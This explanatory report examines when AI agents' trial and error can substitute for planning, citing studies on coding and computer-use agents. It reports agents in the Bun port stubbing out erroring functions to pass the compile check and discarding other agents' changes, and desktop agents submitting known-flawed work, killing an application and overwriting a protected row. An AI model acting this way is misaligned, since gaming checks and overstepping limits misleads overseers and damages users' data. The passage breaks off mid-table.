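# Trial and error in place of planning in AI agents

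## What does it mean to use trial and error instead of planning?

Trial and error means making varied attempts at a problem until one works or the solver gives up. Planning means working out a course of action beforehand by considering where each step would lead. People and animals do both, and so do AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) operates software by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing another. These agents write and repair computer programs, use websites and operate desktop computers, and they often reach a goal with little worked out in advance. A coding agent may write a fix, run the program's tests, read the error message and change the fix, repeating this many times until the program works. An experienced programmer might have fixed the same program by seeing the right change at the start.

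### Finding the way out of a building

Picture a woman who wants to leave a large office building that she does not know. She is the *agent*, the one who chooses actions, and the building is the *environment*, whatever the agent acts on and gets results from. For an AI agent the environment may be a code repository (the folder of files that make up a program), a website, a desktop or a game. Whatever the environment returns after an action is *feedback*. For the woman that means a new corridor or a locked door, and for the AI agent an error message, a test result or a new screen. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents make errors and recover from them, the record of a run up to step $t$ has the form

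$$\tau_{\leq t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t)),$$

where $o_0$ is what the agent sees at the start, $a_i$ is its action at step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation that follows, and $r_i$ is whatever reasoning the agent wrote down before acting.

Now suppose the woman has a floor map. The map is a *world model*, which Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning from reward, defines as "anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond". Tracing possible routes on the map with a finger is *lookahead*, which means predicting the consequences of possible actions before taking one. The route she settles on is a *plan*, a sequence of actions that she chooses before carrying it out.

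Without the map, she has to open doors and look. An *attempt* is one complete try, from the starting point until she succeeds, fails or runs out of patience (or, for an AI agent, budget). A *reset* returns the environment to its starting state so that the last attempt has no effect on the next, as when she gets lost and a guard walks her back to the desk where she began. Resets are easy in software, because restoring a saved copy of the files is usually enough. A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal, such as a sealed courtyard whose door locks behind her. A blind corridor is not a dead end in this sense, because she can walk back out.

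A map shortens the walk. To measure by how much, *Chapter 4 addendum*, a set of university lecture notes on search, divides the length of the path an explorer walks by the length of the best path for someone who knew the layout. An explorer who walks 30 units in a maze where 20 would have been enough scores 1.5. But reading a map takes time too, and maps go out of date. Someone who will leave a building only once loses time if she studies the map for ten minutes to shorten her walk by three.

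### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose someone memorises a route and then walks it with her eyes shut. Engineers call this open-loop control, in which nothing that happens on the way changes the planned actions. If she opens her eyes and corrects herself as she goes, that is closed-loop control. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) applied this distinction to language-model agents and divided the closed-loop ones into two kinds. When something went wrong, some changed only the next action and kept the rest of the plan, while others rewrote everything that remained of the plan.

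Their own system rewrote the plan. In one example, an agent operating a simulated household through text has to put clean lettuce on the dining table. The agent writes a plan as a short program, which checks a prediction after each stage, such as that the agent is now holding the lettuce. When the agent tries to clean the lettuce away from a sink, the check fails. The system then tells the language model where the agent is, what it is holding and what its last three moves were. The model writes a new plan that goes to the sink first, and the agent resumes at the third stage instead of starting over. The model could identify what to change because the result differed from what the plan had predicted.

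Most agents mix planning and correction. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) distinguishes explicit planning, where the agent writes out several steps before carrying them out, from implicit planning, where the model chooses each step as it goes. The usual example of implicit planning is ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Its reasoning can still include some lookahead, since the model may consider what a command would do before issuing it.

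Whether such reasoning deserves the name is in dispute. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that an agent that reasons step by step is merely greedy. In every state $s$ it picks

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s,a),$$

the action $a$ with the highest score $\hat{u}$, where the score reflects how good the action looks now and need not reflect what follows from it. Their proof is easy to picture in the building. Take any fixed rule that ranks the left door above the right one. Somebody can design a building in which the left door opens on the sealed courtyard and the right one on the street, and there the rule earns nothing, however large the prize outside. Keeping several candidate routes alive at once (beam search) does not save the rule, because the designer can add enough tempting doors to push the right one off the list. An accurate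 look through each door before choosing does save it, at least in some buildings.

They also tested the strategies on questions that an agent had to answer by moving link by link through a database of facts. By default, the agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. As the answer lay more links away, accuracy fell quickly when the agent chose step by step and more slowly when it simulated continuations before choosing. All the strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when they forced a tempting wrong one.

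The experiment is good evidence that early choices matter a great deal on long paths. It is weaker evidence that reasoning is not lookahead, because the argument builds that conclusion into its definition of the greedy agent. A model that notes, before acting, that deleting a folder will break the program is predicting a consequence, even if it looks only one step ahead and is sometimes wrong. It seems safer to treat lookahead as a matter of degree. The proof also covers only an agent that gets a single attempt, whereas an agent that can return to the start after a wrong choice can try a different one.

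Some agents simulate actions before taking them. In one family of methods that *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) surveys, the language model proposes actions and predicts the state each would produce, while a search procedure explores the branches before the agent acts. *ProAct* (2026) notes that small errors in predicting the environment accumulate rapidly when an agent simulates several steps. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a ten-step forecast is right throughout only about 60% of the time. An agent that takes a step and reads the result begins the next one from the actual state. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) offers a compromise, in which the agent varies how many steps ahead it imagines.

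### Four ways to try again

The woman without a map has several ways of making up for it, and they ask different things of the building.

She can turn back at a locked door and take another corridor, which is correction within a run. It needs no reset, but the effects of her earlier actions remain, including any damage. It also requires her to do something different the next time. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* uses this requirement to test whether an agent adapts at all. An agent passes if it identifies the kind of error and switches strategy, and fails if it repeats the same call after an error.

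She can go back to her desk and start again, which does need a reset. She may or may not remember what went wrong. An AI agent has information from a failed attempt only if the harness (the software around the model that passes it observations, runs its actions and keeps its notes) carries it over.

If ten people search separately for the way out of a building at the same time, only one needs to find it. The equivalent for a language model is parallel sampling. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request produces different answers, and a user can ask for hundreds. Someone then has to pick out the good one. A *verifier* is an automatic check that accepts or rejects a result, such as a test suite for a program. In the building, the check is easy because anyone can see who has reached the street.

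The last form changes the problem from succeeding at one particular target to succeeding at any of many. Someone who wants to get into a building, and does not care which, can try one door on each of a thousand buildings. A thief who walks down a street testing car doors does the same. This approach needs no reset and no second attempt on any target, but it works only if many different targets would satisfy the goal.

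### Cats, an ant and a robot called Allen

The idea of trial and error is much older than computers. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a terrier, Tony, that could open a garden gate. Morgan had watched Tony learn the trick gradually over many attempts, but a visitor who saw only the end result might have thought the dog understood the latch.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike turned this sort of observation into an experiment in *Animal Intelligence* (1898). He put hungry cats in boxes about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside. In box A, a cat could open the door by clawing or biting a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor, or by rubbing against it in a certain way. Most of the cats squeezed at the gaps and clawed at everything in reach, some for eight or ten minutes, until something they did happened to work. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape the first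 time, then 30, then 90, then 60, and from the fourteenth trial on it never took more than 14 seconds. The useless movements had dropped out and the useful one was, in Thorndike's phrase, "stamped in". The cat does not seem to have worked out the mechanism, since its third escape took three times as long as its second.

Another of Thorndike's boxes had no mechanism for the cats to work out. He let them go whenever they happened to lick themselves, and before long they began licking as soon as he put them in. Studying the box would not have revealed the way out. An agent can foresee what its actions will do only if it already knows of some regularity, and without one it has to begin by trying things.

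In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant has a general sense of where home lies but cannot foresee the obstacles, so it deals with each one as it comes and leaves an irregular path that is hard to describe. Simon hypothesized that the path is complex because the beach is complex, and that the ant itself is quite simple. He thought the same might hold for human thinking. He also noted that an ant travelling this way is easy to trap "into deep detours".

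In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) made a design principle of using trial and error instead of planning. AI researchers had been building machines that kept a symbolic description of their surroundings and reasoned over it. Brooks proposed dropping most of that description because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and complete in every detail, as long as the robot senses it appropriately and often enough. His robot Allen got about without a map. One layer of control made it avoid obstacles, another made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The first layer kept pushing the robot off course, so the third had to monitor how far the robot had actually moved and send down corrections.

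An agent that uses the world as its model, though, has to take an action to find out what it does. Brooks did not want to rule out models entirely, and a historical review of his ideas, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later statement that a robot may hold "partial models of the world". In the same period Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a class of systems that alternate between trial and error in the real world and practice on a learned model of it. A reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted his case for real environments but not for robots, and proposed operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less. Today's coding and computer-use agents work in these environments.

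### The substitution claim

These examples suggest a testable claim, that an agent with weak lookahead can match one with strong lookahead if trials are low-risk, informative and repeatable. A trial is low-risk if the loss from failure is small compared with the value of success. It is informative if its result shows whether it went wrong, and preferably where. It is repeatable if the next trial can start from a position no worse than the last.

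"Match" here refers to how often the agent reaches the goal, and not to how much effort it spends. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that gets out of the building on one attempt in ten has about a 90% chance of getting out at least once in 22 attempts. That matches the success rate of a far-sighted agent that gets out nine times in ten on a single try, but it takes up to 22 times as many attempts. If $p$, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero, no number of attempts helps. Repeated attempts also don't help if the agent makes the same choices every time, as a purely greedy one would after each reset, because the attempts are then not independent.

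The claim matters first for judging what AI systems can do. Language models have a reputation for planning poorly when they work alone, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* repeats that finding from earlier work. If the claim holds, this reputation is a poor guide to how well agents will do at software work, where they can easily rerun the tests. Success at software work would also be a poor guide to whether an agent could manage a task that allows only one try.

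The difference between trial and error and planning also matters for judging danger. A criminal using an agent against thousands of poorly defended computers does not need it to have much foresight. A scheme does require foresight if the first visible failure would alert people who can stop it, or if a mistake is irreversible, and an agent that succeeds by retrying may not have enough.

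## How does a coding or computer-use agent work towards a goal?

An agent can work with little planning only if its actions return information it can use. The harness provides this feedback by running the language model in a loop. The loop goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method that alternates reasoning with acting. SWE-agent, a 2024 research system, applied it to software repair by giving a language model a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing a program's files. Commercial agents still work in much the same way.

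### The loop

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A run begins when a user types a request, such as "fix the failing tests". The harness then assembles the *context*, the text that the model works from. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the context holds the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use and the conversation so far. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also lists the project's written conventions and notes from earlier sessions. Most of the project's source code is not in the context, so the model asks to open a file to see what it contains.

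The model writes a response, which may include requests to use tools, for instance to read a file, change some lines or run a command. It chooses what to do based on everything in its context, not a scripted order, and any lookahead happens at this point. Users can adjust how much the model reasons.

The harness first checks whether the user permits the requested action. If not, it returns a refusal, and the model usually tries something else. Otherwise, it runs the tool and adds the output to the context, and the model responds again. Anthropic calls each round trip a turn.

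The loop stops when the model writes a response with no tool request. A user can also interrupt it or cap the number of turns or the money spent, but there is no cap by default. A run therefore normally ends because the model judges that it has finished. The basic loop has no separate check on that judgement, so an agent can stop without having run the tests.

Long runs are also difficult because the context has a limited size. When it fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early in the run. An agent that chooses its actions based on what it has seen can therefore lose some of that information.

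### One bug and two edits

In Anthropic's example of the loop, the agent runs a test suite, sees three failures, reads two files and makes one edit, after which all three tests pass. A repair that takes two edits shows the trial and error better. Suppose an online shop displays ten products per page and calculates the number of pages as `n // 10 + 1`, where `n` is the number of products and `//` divides and drops the remainder. This correctly gives 3 pages for 25 products, but it also gives 3 for 20 products, so customers find an empty last page.

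| Step | What comes back | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests to reproduce the fault | 20 products: expected 2, got 3 | No idea yet of what is wrong |
| Open the function named in the error | The line `n // 10 + 1` | A reaction to the message |
| Delete the `+ 1` | The file changes | A little foresight: 20 products should now give 2 |
| Run the tests | 20 products pass; 25 products: expected 3, got 2 | Nothing new |
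| Change the line to `(n + 9) // 10` | The file changes | A reaction to the failure, plus foresight about both cases |
| Run the tests | All pass | Nothing new |
| Report and stop | | A judgement that the tests are enough |

A programmer with more foresight would have tried 25 products in her head and found the right formula before editing the line. The agent found it one edit later, after a few more seconds of testing. The second edit still took some understanding, because the failing test showed that the answer for 25 products was wrong but not which formula would correct it. An agent with no understanding could have put the `+ 1` back and alternated between two wrong lines until its budget ran out.

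The agent also relied heavily on the test for 25 products. Without it, the agent would have stopped after the first edit and left the shop with a worse bug than before. This report later discusses what happens when tests are faulty or missing.

### Correction over many steps

That repair needed one correction, but longer tasks need many more. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a single failure spoils the result, errors compound as they do in a long forecast. The whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$, which is only 36% for twenty steps at 95% each.

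Now suppose the agent notices every failed step and tries it once more with the same odds. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, and

$$(1 - 0.0025)^{20} \approx 0.95.$$

The agent has not become any better at a single action, yet its success on the whole task has gone from about one in three to nineteen in twenty. If it notices only a fraction $d$ of its failures, the chance becomes

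$$\bigl(p + (1-p)\,d\,p\bigr)^{n},$$

which for $d = 0.5$ comes to about 59%.

These calculations make the agent look more reliable than it is, because they assume that a failed step does no lasting damage and that the second try is independent of the first. An agent that misread the request will probably misread it again. Even so, the calculations show how much the agent's success depends on $d$, that is, on whether it notices a failed step.

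### Does the agent notice that nothing happened?

An agent can easily miss that an action had no effect. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a simulated company that has to message several colleagues about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, the agent tries to switch to its conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click is malformed and the screen does not change. The agent carries on as though it had switched and sends Mark's message to Mike.

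To measure how often this happens, they froze runs at such moments, gave various models the same history and current screen, and asked for the next action. Another language model graded each action as faithful to what the agent had seen, incomplete, or hallucinated, meaning based on something made up or misread. When the environment had not changed as expected, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two versions of Llama.

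These figures do not show how often a current agent misses a failed click in ordinary work, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the researchers picked moments at which agents tend to go wrong. The grader also agreed with human judges only about three-quarters of the time. Still, it was plausible to assume that models of that generation noticed half of their failures.

In another part of the benchmark, the environment had explicitly told the agent that an earlier action was an error, and 11 of the 13 models hallucinated less often there. The tasks in the two parts differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the expectation that a written error message is harder to overlook than an unchanged screen.

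### Code and screens

Coding agents get a lot of written error messages. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language and usually gives the file and line of the error. Tests return a pass or a failure. Version control keeps earlier states of the files, and Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the agent can return to an earlier version. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to make checks as quantitative as possible, because the model can then verify its own work more easily.

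An agent that operates a desktop through the screen has to work out from the screenshot after each click whether the click registered, the page has finished loading and the action had the intended result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the XLANG Lab research group and collaborators, tests this on 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. One task is to file an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The best agent as of June 2026, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed 13%. Comparable agents had scored around 80% on the older OSWorld, whose tasks take about two minutes.

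Much of that fall must come from the length of the tasks. As the arithmetic predicts for agents that seldom correct themselves, the models made a lot of partial progress but got something wrong somewhere. No model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Feedback can also be incomplete or out of date. A website can accept an agent's expense claim even if the amounts are wrong or documents are missing. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up drifts across the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks on it.

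Actions are also harder to undo. Claude Code's snapshots cover files, so they cannot reverse a change to a remote database or a deployed service, and a desktop agent cannot take back an email it has sent. Some agents continued despite this difficulty. One repeatedly killed a word processor and ignored its warnings about document recovery.

Some agents use code to do work they could do through the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and other programmatic routes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) builds both methods into its harness, which can click and run shell commands on the same virtual machine. Text output is easier to check than a picture, but working through code has its own risks. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases.

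### How agents spend their steps

*OSWorld 2.0* also classifies what the agents did, in windows of five steps. Working out what was on the screen took the largest share, 15.5%, followed by working out how the tools behaved and extracting information. Execution took 10.1% and verification 9.8%. Error recovery and repair together took less than 7% for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair.

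The small share for repair is unlikely to mean that the agents made few mistakes or fixed them quickly. Their completion rates were low, and the researchers found that some agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with a budget of 150 steps as with 300 or 500, and a larger budget doesn't help an agent that already believes it has finished.

### Porting Bun

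A far more successful case comes from a coding project with unusually good checks. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, was about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. It kept having memory errors, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, would have rejected. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May, with around 64 copies of Claude working at the peak. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

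When the agents had finished the first version, none of it worked. What followed was correction on a very large scale, with four kinds of check:

- The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the harness shared out among the agents as a list of jobs.
- Two reviewers, also copies of Claude, examined each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
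- Bun's existing tests, over 60,000 of them on Linux, were in a third language and so applied to the new program unaltered.
- An automatic system ran those tests on six platforms. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

The order mattered because the tests could not run until the program compiled. When the agents were told to make the code compile, they got around the check by replacing some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, until Sumner gave the reviewers a stricter rule. At first, the agents shared working copies of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded the others' changes.

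This trial and error followed a plan. Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and the result became a written guide. Agents then determined how long each data structure's memory had to last. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. The old program also served as a detailed specification, since each new file had an old one to match. Most of the foresight came from Sumner and the existing code, and the agents had to plan ahead mainly for local repairs.

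Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and there is no comparison run. In an outside check, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of the then unreleased Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code. This supports the claim that Anthropic ships the new program but tells us little about its quality. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, a necessary operation ended up inside a check that Rust strips out of release builds, so the debug build, which developers use for testing, worked and the release build did not.

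### What remains of planning

Agents still make explicit plans. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and proposes a course of action without editing the source files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a separate planner cannot use the tools that change files, and a person approves its plan or sends it back. An earlier version of that design switched the main agent in and out of a planning state, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back and got stuck. Much of the work in planning is reading, which gives the agent feedback without risk.

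Plans also help the people overseeing an agent. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described planning with an agent to cut down on reviewing and repairing code afterwards. One thought it "better to have a design up front". So a plan can be worth having even if the agent would do equally well without it.

Anthropic seems to be phasing out to-do lists. According to its *Todo tracking*, Claude Code offers list tools by default only with Claude Opus 4.7 and other models of that generation or older, because newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. This is a developer's judgement about its own models, and a list of remaining tasks involves little lookahead anyway.

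Planning is popular, but evidence on whether it makes agents more successful is limited. *From Plan to Action* (2026) is a large study of agents fixing software faults reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agents' instructions included a standard plan, which they followed to varying degrees. Following it helped every agent fix more faults. But the plan was a sequence of phases, which is different from predicting what a particular edit will do.

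In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) gave agents playing simple games a planner that simulated up to three moves ahead and recommended the next one. The agents also reflected on their past moves. This combination raised the smallest model's planning score by 0.19 on a scale normalised by game, and lowered the largest model's by about 0.15. Results varied widely between runs, with only three runs per condition, and the models were open ones from 2024 and early 2025.

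It is still unclear whether the plan files that developers store alongside their code have any effect on outcomes in everyday software work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined such files and names this as its most pressing open question. It proposes comparing changes made with and without a plan file by how quickly developers accept them and how often they later reverse them.

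## When does feedback make up for weak lookahead?

How much a plan helps depends on the task. For example, a combination lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million possible combinations, only one of which opens it. Someone who doesn't know the code and tries each combination in turn needs about 500,000 tries on average.

Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit, so she can find the digits one at a time. The correct digit is equally likely to come up on any of her ten tries, so a dial takes 5.5 tries on average and all six take 33. A seventh dial would multiply the work on the silent lock by ten but add only 5.5 tries on the clicking one.

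Foresight helps much more on the silent lock than on the clicking one. Suppose she guesses correctly that the first three digits are the owner's house number. This cuts the average number of tries from 500,000 to 500 on the silent lock, but only from 33 to 16.5 on the clicking lock, which saves her perhaps a minute. Someone who would never have thought of the house number can still open the clicking lock almost as quickly.

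If the lock jams for good after three wrong entries, neither average matters, because she will never get that far. Her chance of opening the silent lock is three in a million. Clicks raise it only to 28 in a million. She can try at most two wrong digits across all six dials, so she needs to know most of the code before she starts.

The locks make the conditions for substitution more exact:

- Feedback has to show partial progress. The silent lock also gives feedback after every try, but it is always "no" until the last one.
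- Trials have to be cheap. If each digit took a day to try, the clicking lock would take a month.
- The agent has to be able to reset the environment, or at least to carry on from where an error leaves it.
- There must be no dead ends, such as the jam.

The last two conditions can partly substitute for each other. An agent that can restore a saved copy of its files loses only one attempt when it reaches a dead end. If the environment has no dead ends, the agent can always work its way back and may not need a reset.

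A reset is also much less useful to an agent that forgets. Suppose any wrong digit sends all the dials back to zero. If she remembers the digits she has found, she has to re-enter them after each reset, and the average rises from 33 settings to about 100. If she forgets them, she needs six correct guesses in a row, which takes about a million runs on average.

### What an attempt costs

If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs $1/p$ attempts on average and pays $c/p$. Suppose it spends an extra $k$ on planning before each attempt, which raises the chance of success to $p'$. Planning then pays when

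$$\frac{c+k}{p'} < \frac{c}{p}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{p'}{p} > 1 + \frac{k}{c}.$$

In other words, planning has to raise the chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the cost of an attempt.

Suppose a coding agent has a one-in-five chance of fixing a bug each time it tries. If the tests take a minute, it needs five minutes on average. If three minutes of planning before each attempt raised its chances to one in two, each attempt would take four minutes and the expected total would be eight, so the agent does better to keep guessing. If the tests take an hour, guessing takes five hours on average and planning cuts that to about two. Planning improves the odds equally in both cases, but each failed test run takes sixty times as long in the second.

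If one plan serves every later attempt, the agent plans only once, and the comparison becomes $k + c/p'$ against $c/p$. The two are equal in the one-minute example. The inequality ignores learning, and an agent that learns from each failure will do better than $c/p$. It also has no term for a failure that rules out further attempts, which a later section covers.

### Blocks on a table

Few experiments vary the feedback while keeping the model and the task the same. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, came close to this using Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a given arrangement. They took 102 puzzles from a planning competition, allowed 180 seconds for each, and used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

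In the direct method, the model wrote out a whole plan and a program checked it. If the plan failed, the model started over without being told why. In the step-by-step method, the model worked as an agent in a simulator, making one move at a time and seeing the new arrangement after each. It could also ask for a list of legal moves or reset the puzzle. For comparison, the researchers ran Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that searches systematically and uses no language model.

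| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up early | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| One move at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | none |

A model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which largely determine what it costs to run. Moving step by step made a run about six times as expensive and solved 5% more puzzles, so it fails the cost test badly. Each of the three extra solutions took nearly five million tokens.

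It is unclear whether the step-by-step method solves more puzzles. It solved three more, but each method ran only once per puzzle. The sampling error on each percentage is almost five points, so a second run could easily put the other method ahead.

In six cases, the agent stopped early because it had decided the puzzle was unsolvable. It was wrong about four of them, which the direct method solved, and presumably about the other two, since a solver can always put every block on the table and build the goal from there.

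Blocksworld is a useful test because it meets most of the conditions for trial and error to work. Moves are easy to try, the agent can reset, and there are no dead ends. But the simulator only confirmed that a move was legal and showed the result, without indicating whether the agent was any closer to the goal. Göbel and colleagues think this is why interaction helped so little. They argue that coding agents get outside feedback from test failures and compiler errors, whereas their agent had to judge its own progress.

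The lock example supports this explanation, but the experiment did not test it. As a next step, the researchers suggest adding a distance-to-goal signal to the simulator and checking whether the agent then solves more puzzles.

The time limit may also have held the agent back. The agent took around two minutes to carry out one 186-move plan, and at that pace it could not have finished a plan much longer than 300 moves. Fast Downward's plans for the hardest puzzles it solved averaged about 375 moves, even after it had spent time shortening them. The model's plans were usually shorter, though.

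The direct method also involved trial and error, because the model could keep submitting plans to a checker. It typically made two attempts at the puzzles it solved and 15 at those it failed. So the experiment compares two ways of retrying, and it doesn't show how well the model plans with only one try.

### When an illegal move ends the run

In that simulator, the agent faced no penalty for an illegal move. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) examines what happens when an illegal move ends the run. The researchers wrote 50 planning tasks in plain English, ten of them impossible, and gave them to four models. In the offline setting, a model had to submit a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the online setting, an agent used tools to act one step at a time. It could check the current state without risk, but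 its first illegal action ended the run.

Working online should never be harder than planning offline, because an agent can read the task, plan exactly as it would offline, and then carry out the plan. The researchers prove that an online agent will do at least as well if it has enough steps, and they allowed enough to check the state before every action of the shortest plan. Yet the best offline combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while no online agent solved more than 40%. The online agents changed the state far more often than they checked it, and illegal actions ended most of their failed runs.

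The models may have acted as though any mistake would produce an error message, as it does in most coding work. The study did not test this explanation, and at least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, dates from early 2025. The study does show that an agent can have good feedback available and fail to ask for it.

Adding more structure around the model did not reliably help either. An agent with a critic and a memory of past failures did no better than the plain ReAct loop. More elaborate prompting used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a simple request, with no clear gain. Both agents and offline models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made the opposite mistake in Blocksworld by declaring solvable puzzles impossible, so models seem to err in both directions when judging whether they can succeed.

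### Losing track

The lock is also convenient because all six dials are in view. An agent working on a larger task has to keep track of things it can't see, such as which files it has changed or which door a key fits. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) measured how well agents do this.

The researchers built three simulated environments: a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, a building with locked doors and switches, and a chain of tools that depended on one another's outputs. The agent kept a written record of the current state and updated it after every action. The simulator recorded the true state, so the researchers could compare the two at each step. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on.

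In the object puzzle, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had to track five things and never did when it had to track 20 or more. A finer scan showed its success rate dropping at about 14. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models fail at higher counts, but in their figures GPT-4o failed at a lower count than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

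In 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the drop, the record became seriously inaccurate before the first illegal action, usually about two steps earlier. In most of the rest, both happened at the same step. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the object puzzle, the record matched 84% of the true state three steps before the first illegal action and 39% when it happened. So the agent's moves might have been sensible if its record had been accurate.

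The finding that the record usually fails first looks solid, at least for these small simulations and this agent design. The comparison to a phase transition, such as water boiling, is more doubtful. The researchers chose the object puzzle as their main test partly because success had dropped steeply in pilot runs, and errors that compound over many steps can also produce a steep drop.

The agents lost track even though they received an accurate observation after every action, so feedback isn't enough if the agent has to piece together many observations from memory. In software, an agent can often look again instead. A coding agent that has forgotten what is in a folder can list its contents, which follows Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. But the agent has to realise that it should look, and the agents in the planning tasks seldom did.

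### Early mistakes that nothing reveals

Wang and colleagues, who argue that step-by-step reasoning is greedy (see the first section), also claim that greedy agents cannot recover from early mistakes. In their database questions, an agent that chose one link at a time took a tempting wrong link at the first step in 56% of cases. It made its first error after 1.6 steps on average, and after that error it succeeded only 5.4% of the time.

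Wang and colleagues proposed FLARE to fix this. Before each move, the model suggests a few actions and simulates where each would lead, by default three steps ahead. It then scores the resulting paths to find which first action looks best. The agent takes that action and repeats the process from the new state. With FLARE, agents fell for the first-step trap 18% of the time and recovered from their first error in about 30% of cases. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent operates through text, FLARE raised the success rate of a ReAct agent from 61% to 78%.

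Looking ahead clearly helped these models, which were 2024 versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) and allowed to think before acting scored 77% in ALFWorld without simulating anything, so practice can apparently teach a model much of what the search found.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low recovery rate to step-by-step reasoning, but it could equally come from combining such reasoning with an environment that never reports an error. In the database, a link that leads away from the answer looks like any other link, and no test fails when the agent follows it. Some wrong links can even look like progress to an agent that chooses links by how promising they seem. A coding agent that makes an equally short-sighted edit will often find out when the tests run. Wang and colleagues did not vary the feedback, so their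 results cannot show which explanation is right.

### Does the verifier do the work?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has long argued that people overestimate language models' ability to correct themselves. In the group's view, the model supplies guesses, and a reliable external check turns them into solutions. In an early test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), a model solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld puzzles when it checked its own plans and 88 when an external program checked them.

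Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, then tested the parts of the process separately. They gave GPT-4 100 instances each of four problems. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring, it colours points so that no two linked points match. The other two problems are Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names disguised. The table gives the percentage solved.

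| | One answer | Model criticises itself, up to 15 rounds | Verifier names the first error, up to 15 rounds | Up to 15 fresh answers, verifier picks | Up to 25 fresh answers, verifier picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
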